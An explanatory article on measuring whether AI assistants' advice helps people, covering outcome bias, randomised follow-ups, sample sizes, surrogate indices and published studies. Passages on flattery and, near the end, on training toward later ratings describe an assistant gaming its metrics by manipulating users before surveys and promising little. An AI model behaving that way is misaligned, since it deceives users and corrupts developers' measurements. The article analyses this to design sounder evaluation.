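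Judgements made after the outcome are a poor measure of advice about one-off gambles, and a worse measure of preventive advice. Even if insurance against a one-in-100 disaster is worth buying, 99 of every 100 people who buy it will never use it. Some will resent the cost, though they were right to buy the insurance. For an operation or an investment, the odds at the time are a better guide to the quality of the advice than how one patient or investor feels afterwards.

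### What averaging removes

Developers can collect ratings from far more people than any one user could ask, which solves part of the problem. Suppose each later rating $R_i$ is the sum of what the advice deserves, a bias that all users share, and one user's luck:

$$R_i = Q + B + L_i$$

The effect of luck averages out to zero over many ratings. If tenants give five stars after a refund and two after a refusal, the letter will average 4.4 stars and the phone call 3.5. The average of 100 ratings for the letter will typically be within about 0.12 of 4.4, which is precise enough to tell the two apart.

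Outcome bias therefore distorts an average of many ratings less than it distorts a single rating. Each tenant reads too much into her own result, but the average reflects how often the advice succeeds, which no tenant could see from her own case.

This works only if users' luck is mostly independent. If an assistant tells 10,000 people to buy the same shares and the market crashes, they will all be unlucky together. With $n$ users, a standard deviation of σ for each user's luck and a correlation of ρ between any two users,

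$$\text{variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

For σ = 1.2 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.38, however many people give ratings.

The shared bias *B* doesn't shrink. If it is the same for two kinds of advice, it cancels when developers compare them, but regret over acting would lower the rating of only the advice to act. Suppose that waiting gets the deposit back 75% of the time. Waiting then averages 4.25 stars, below the 4.4 the letter should get. But if tenants whose letters fail regret having acted and give one star instead of two, the letter's average drops to 4.2, below waiting.

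A developer couldn't detect that difference with 100 ratings of each, but could be almost certain with 100,000 of each that users prefer the advice to wait. The developer would then train the assistant to give worse advice. The useless cold remedy would also keep its high average however many people rated it, because nearly all of them would have got better anyway.

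## Measuring assistant quality when ratings change over time

Averaging later ratings removes the effect of luck but not the errors that users share. Immediate ratings also have shared errors, but different ones. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant's advice helps people therefore needs several measures with different errors. The table compares the main candidates. Its last row, random assignment, is a way to compare versions of the assistant using any of the other measures.

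| Measure | What it captures | Delay | Cost | Main bias | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | Whether the user likes the reply | Seconds | Very low | Few people rate, and they don't know the outcome | Easy, by flattery |
| Delayed surveys | Whether the user is glad of the advice | Days to months | Medium | Non-response and outcome bias | Harder, by influencing how users see the result |
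| Expert review | Whether the advice looks sound | Days | High | Experts don't see how users apply it | Moderate, by sounding professional |
| Transcript classifiers | Signs of flattery, regret or harm | Hours | Low | They miss what happens after the chat | Moderate, by avoiding tell-tale wording |
| Simulated outcomes | What a model predicts will happen | Minutes | Low | The simulator's own errors | Moderate, by exploiting those errors |
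| Return visits | Whether people keep using the assistant | Days to months | Very low | Dependence looks like success | Easy, by reminders |
| Objective results | Exam marks, money recovered | Weeks to years | High | Many benefits leave no record | Hard, except by "teaching to the test" |
| Random assignment | The difference a version makes | Depends on the measure | Medium to high | Uneven drop-out | As easy as the measure it uses |

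### Expert review and simulated users

Experts have no personal stake in hearing good news, and researchers can ask them to consider how advice would work out over time. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches. The experts read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, each with four anonymous replies: two popular ones from the forum, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. They ranked the replies first by overall effectiveness, then by how much each would help if the person followed it consistently over the next few months.

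Raters scored GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equally on the first question. On the second, they scored GPT-4o higher than GPT-5, though the difference was not statistically significant, and both models led the human replies by more than on the first. In a second study, 49 similar raters compared replies that an AI had edited. Edited forum replies ranked highest overall, but edited GPT-4o replies ranked highest for long-term benefit.

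Asking raters about the next few months therefore takes little effort and may change which reply they prefer. But their answers are still forecasts. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues told raters to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently, which is often the hard part when the problem is self-discipline. They didn't check what happened to anyone who had posted.

Experts who read a reply also can't tell how a user will interpret it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control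 group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time when given the full scenarios. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group identified relevant conditions more often and the right course of action about as often.

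Much of the information was lost in the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of chats, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 chats that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model named a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, only a third of which were correct, and users were little better than chance at picking the right ones.

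A reviewer who saw only the models' answers to the full scenarios, or only their scores on a standard medical exam, would have missed all of this. Users of models that scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition were sometimes right less than 20% of the time.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real users did. The simulated patients' performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose what to do, and it did not predict how well they named conditions. This is another reason to be cautious about training on simulated hindsight.

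The data are from 2024, and the participants were pretending to be ill. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a developer would have to test that with people.

### Return visits

Companies often count how many users come back, because the data arrive automatically and cover everyone. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, estimated how much these counts depend on the quality of an answer. The researchers, at Apple, chose one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users of a voice assistant and had reviewers judge whether the response was helpful. They then compared users who had received a helpful response with those who had received an unhelpful one, adjusting for factors such as how active each user had been before.

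About 24 hours after an unhelpful response from a voice assistant, users were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned, the largest difference at any point. After about a week, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Users usually know at once if a voice assistant has failed to set an alarm or find the weather forecast. If even those failures hardly affect return visits after a week, bad career advice that sounded good at the time probably won't affect them much either.

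Xiu and colleagues also found that new users learned to ask for things the assistant could do, so an assistant's success rate can rise without any improvement in the assistant. Continued use is also an imperfect measure of quality, because someone who regrets taking an assistant's relationship advice may keep using it for recipes, and the company will count them as a loyal user.

People may also return to an assistant more often when it is doing them no good. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people over time and found that those who engaged more with chatbots tended to have lower well-being, partly because they spent less time with others in person. The study didn't assign anyone to use chatbots more, so people who were already unhappy may have turned to them. Good advice can also remove the reason to return, as when a tenant gets her deposit back and has no more questions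 about her landlord.

### A randomised follow-up

The most direct way to compare versions of an assistant is to assign them to users at random and ask those users to rate the advice again once they have had time to act on it. Suppose a developer is choosing between version A, which is encouraging, and version B, which is blunter.

The developer invites people who have just asked for personal advice, then randomly assigns those who agree to version A or B. Assignment comes after they have asked and agreed, so the version can't affect who takes part. Each person stays on the same version until the follow-up, because switching would mix the effects of the two.

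Participants rate the advice when they receive it. The developer stores this rating with the advice, because participants would not reliably remember their rating later.

After a delay, the developer shows users the same advice and asks them to rate it again. The developer should set the delay in advance for each kind of question, perhaps a week for a difficult message and three months for a change of job. If users choose when to answer, those who get bad results quickly may answer before those whose good results take longer. The survey also asks whether they acted on the advice, what happened, and whether the original problem has improved.

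Everyone receives the survey, including people who ignored the advice. The developer then compares everyone assigned to version A with everyone assigned to version B, an *intention-to-treat* analysis. Comparing only the people who acted would undo the benefit of random assignment, because the versions may persuade different people to act.

Suppose half of users are well organised and will later give any advice four stars, while the other half will give any advice three. Version A persuades everyone to act, and version B persuades only the organised half. Among people who acted, B averages 4 and A averages 3.5, so B looks better. Among everyone assigned to each version, both average 3.5, which is correct because the version made no difference to anyone's rating.

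Developers should choose between versions of an assistant by the later rating or by a measure of how much the advice helped, not by the gap between the first and later ratings. If version A averages 4.2 at first and 3.4 later, and version B averages 3.9 and then 3.7, B is probably better because its later rating is higher. A version that averages 2.0 both times would have no gap, but it would be worse than both.

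### How many people a follow-up needs

With two groups of equal size, the number of people who must answer in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the smallest difference the developer wants to be able to detect, in standard deviations. The first *z* is 1.960 if the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The second is 0.842 for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if there is one. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations,

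$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

If later ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.12 stars. A single user would not notice it, but it could matter across millions of users. A large difference can be detected with far fewer people. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, later ratings of the two assistants differed by more than a star, and about 20 people per group would be enough to detect that.

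The formula gives the number of answers needed, so if only half of the participants reply, the developer needs 3,140 participants in each group. The developer also needs far fewer answers when inviting only people who asked for advice. Suppose the developer instead surveys all users, and the better version improves the outcome by 0.1 standard deviations for the 6% who wanted personal advice and does nothing for the rest. The average difference is only 0.006 standard deviations, and the developer needs about 436,000 answers per group.

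A large company can easily recruit a few thousand users, but keeping them on one version of an assistant for three months is harder when new versions come out every few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that typical experiments last between three days and three months.

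### Two weeks without AI

Comparing two versions of an assistant can't show whether people would be better off using it less. Zhao and colleagues addressed that question with a trial in which they had ChatGPT users give up AI for either one day or 14 days. The trial also shows several of the difficulties of running a randomised follow-up.

The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which by the formula needs about 175 people per group. They recruited 625 people in total, but the effect on loneliness was only 0.10. They could still detect it because they surveyed people up to five times and compared them with their own starting levels. Even so, the published result implies they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1. Trials with limited power tend to overestimate the small effects they detect, because underestimates don't reach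 statistical significance.

Of the 263 people who completed the 14-day condition, 49 broke the rules and used AI, even though a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. The main analysis kept them in the group. Removing them would have meant comparing the more disciplined members of one group with nearly all of the other.

Drop-out also differed between the groups, with 85.9% of the 14-day group completing the final survey of the main study, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. This may be because people earned a bonus of $80 for complying for 14 days and $5.71 for complying for one day. About one in seven of those who finished in the 14-day group would probably have dropped out if they had been in the one-day group. If their loneliness had fallen by half a standard deviation more than other people's for unrelated reasons, the groups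 would have differed by about 0.07 standard deviations even if giving up AI had no effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to correct for drop-out, but weighting can only correct for characteristics that they recorded.

The results depended on what the researchers measured and when. People who gave up AI for 14 days interacted with others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and spent about as long working. Giving up AI had no significant effect on their mood or broader well-being. They felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the other group, but only in a survey two weeks after the trial ended.

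A developer can't use such a trial to choose between versions of an assistant, because it measures the effect of all AI use at once. This trial also left out the people who value AI most, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week.

### Predicting late outcomes from early measures

Waiting months to compare every version would slow development, so companies often use early results to predict later ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early measures into one prediction.

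The method uses two sets of data. The first contains people's early measures *S*, their background characteristics *X* and their eventual outcome *Y*. It doesn't need to come from an experiment. The *surrogate index* is the average outcome in these data for people with given early measures and characteristics:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

The second set comes from a new experiment in which only the early measures are available so far. If the experiment assigns people at random to the new version (*W* = 1) or the old one (*W* = 0), the predicted effect on the late outcome is the difference between their average scores on the index:

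$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 0\,]$$

For an assistant, *Y* might be benefit after three months, and the early measures might be thumbs ratings and the accuracy of the advice. Suppose that past data give a predicted benefit of 0.1 times thumbs plus 0.6 times accuracy. A new version gains 0.10 in thumbs and loses 0.05 in accuracy. Its predicted benefit changes by

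$$0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times (-0.05) = 0.01 - 0.03 = -0.02$$

The new version scores 0.02 lower, so the developer should probably keep the old one even though users like the new one better.

The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the version affects the late outcome only through the early measures in the index. A flattering version might violate this assumption, for example by making users less willing to apologise to their friends. The index would miss any resulting harm that thumbs ratings and accuracy don't capture.

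A second assumption, *comparability*, is that the early measures predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old data. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses ad clicks to predict purchases. Clicks predict purchases well when the ads are informative, but a clickbait ad attracts clicks from people who don't want the product.

Thumbs ratings could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose that in past data, a 0.10 rise in thumbs ratings usually came with a 0.05 rise in accuracy. An index based only on thumbs ratings would then give them a weight of 0.4, because the weight would also include the effect of accuracy. It would predict that the new version is 0.04 better, while the fuller index predicts that it is 0.02 worse. Including several early measures makes this kind of mistake less likely.

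Hidden causes can distort the weights too. People with calm lives may rate advice more generously and also be better off three months later, which would give thumbs ratings too much weight. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes can contribute to a *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves the early measures but makes the late outcome worse. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for handling hidden causes.

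The surrogate index has worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job training experiment in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters, using data from three other sites. The predicted effect on employment was close to the real one, and its standard error was 35% smaller. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index soon became indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months.

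In both cases, though, the early measures included an early version of the late outcome. Early employment predicted later employment, and early revenue predicted later revenue. A thumbs-up doesn't measure whether the user's life has improved, so early answers about whether the problem has improved would probably be a better basis for the index.

The workshop's experts thought that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), an analysis of tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. It concludes that running more tests is worth the loss in reliability.

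But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the ranking system for a random group of users. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time after three weeks, but watch time had more than recovered after three months. Making an assistant more flattering or less accurate is also a change to content quality, so the 95% figure gives a developer little reassurance. These companies also measured how much people used their products, not whether those people benefited.

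To find out whether an index works, a developer has to run at least a few experiments long enough to observe the late outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

### What developers say they measure

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

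The first of these is a sensible aim, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it can tell when someone has succeeded. The woman who came for a message to her ex-partner left with one, so her visit could count as a success. Return visits are easier to measure but have the problems described above. The company also says that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, instead of answering for them. If the assistant recommends nothing, researchers can't later ask users whether its recommendation worked, but they can ask whether the conversation helped them decide.

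OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams using either ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems, or ordinary online resources without AI. OpenAI compared students by the group they were assigned to, because not all of them used study mode to the same extent. Students assigned to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but showed no clear difference in neuroscience.

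The company acknowledges that one exam can't show whether the gains last. It has worked with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to develop measures that combine automatic grading of conversations, tracking of the same students over time, and standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking. The measures can also include exam scores from schools. The partners are studying them with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

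When OpenAI announced this in March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted the lack of published long-term results. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* questioned a company inventing a new measure to evaluate its own product. That concern is reasonable for the automatic graders, which OpenAI can adjust, but it applies less to exam scores and tests that other organisations designed.

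OpenAI (2026) reports on AI adoption in its *Signals* series, but adoption measures how many people use AI, not whether it helps them. In a controlled study, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's voice mode briefly was associated with better emotional well-being, while using it for long periods every day was associated with worse well-being. A survey after a single session could therefore miss the worse well-being associated with heavy use.

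Anthropic's studies of personal guidance and disempowerment rely mainly on classifying transcripts, and Meta judged its chat characters largely by engagement. None of these publications compares how people randomly assigned to different versions of an assistant later rate its advice, although the companies already have the users and testing systems to do this.

### Privacy and missing answers

A follow-up has to link a person's later answer to an earlier conversation, so the developer must keep data that it might otherwise delete. Removing names only partly protects people, because a detailed account of someone's divorce may still identify them. Stronger protection can also make the data less useful. Xiu and colleagues identified users only by a random number for each device, so they couldn't tell when two people shared a phone or when one person used two.

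One option is to ask for the later rating inside the original conversation, then send the researchers only the two ratings, the assistant version and the broad topic. The notification inviting users to give that rating should mention only that they agreed to look back at some earlier advice, because a message like "How did leaving your husband go?" could do serious harm if someone else saw it on a shared tablet.

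Many people won't answer a follow-up survey. About 95% of participants returned in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, but they had signed up for a study with two sessions. Users of a commercial product are much less likely to reply, and those who do can differ a lot from those who don't, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people with a difficult message to send.

Suppose 60% of users reply, and 70% of those are glad they received the advice. The true share among all users is then between 42%, if none of the others are glad, and 82%, if all of them are. The developer can narrow this range by paying a random sample of the non-responders to answer. If nearly all of that sample reply and 45% are glad, the estimate for all users is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%.

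Random assignment keeps the comparison between versions fair only if non-response affects them equally. A flattering version could make users like the assistant more and so be more willing to answer its surveys. The developer should therefore compare response rates as well as ratings.

### When a later rating becomes a training target

A developer with good later ratings may want to train the assistant to increase them. Sigerson and colleagues describe how measures of this kind can fail. Suppose people who are active on day seven are usually still active on day 60. A team can raise day-seven activity by sending a notification every seven days, but those extra visits are a poor guide to who will still be active on day 60.

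An assistant could learn similar tricks to raise later ratings. If it can remember earlier conversations, it might check in with users shortly before the survey and persuade them that a bad result was for the best. It might promise very little, so that almost any outcome is a pleasant surprise. Because of outcome bias, it would also learn to avoid sound advice that sometimes fails badly.

Later ratings are also awkward to train on. A user acts on only one reply, so no alternative reply to the same message gets a later rating. As with thumbs ratings, a model could therefore be trained on differences between people as if they were differences between replies. The developer may also have replaced the model that wrote the advice by the time the ratings arrive. Simulated hindsight avoids the delay and can score two replies to the same message, but its scores are only as accurate as the simulator's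 predictions of what would happen.

It seems safer to use later ratings mainly to check the early measures. A developer could use them every few months to update the weights in a surrogate index. It could also keep at least one measure out of training, such as whether tenants got their deposits back. If later ratings rise but the share of tenants who recover their money doesn't, the assistant has probably learned to improve the ratings without improving its advice. An outside organisation could run the surveys at times the assistant can't predict, which would make it harder for the assistant to influence the answers.

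When developers use a measure to choose which version to release, the chosen version can look better than it is, even if the measure plays no part in training. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions and gets 1,570 later ratings for each. By luck alone, the version with the highest average will typically score about 0.05 standard deviations above its true value. That is half the difference the follow-up was designed to detect, so the developer should test the winner again with new users before concluding that it is better.
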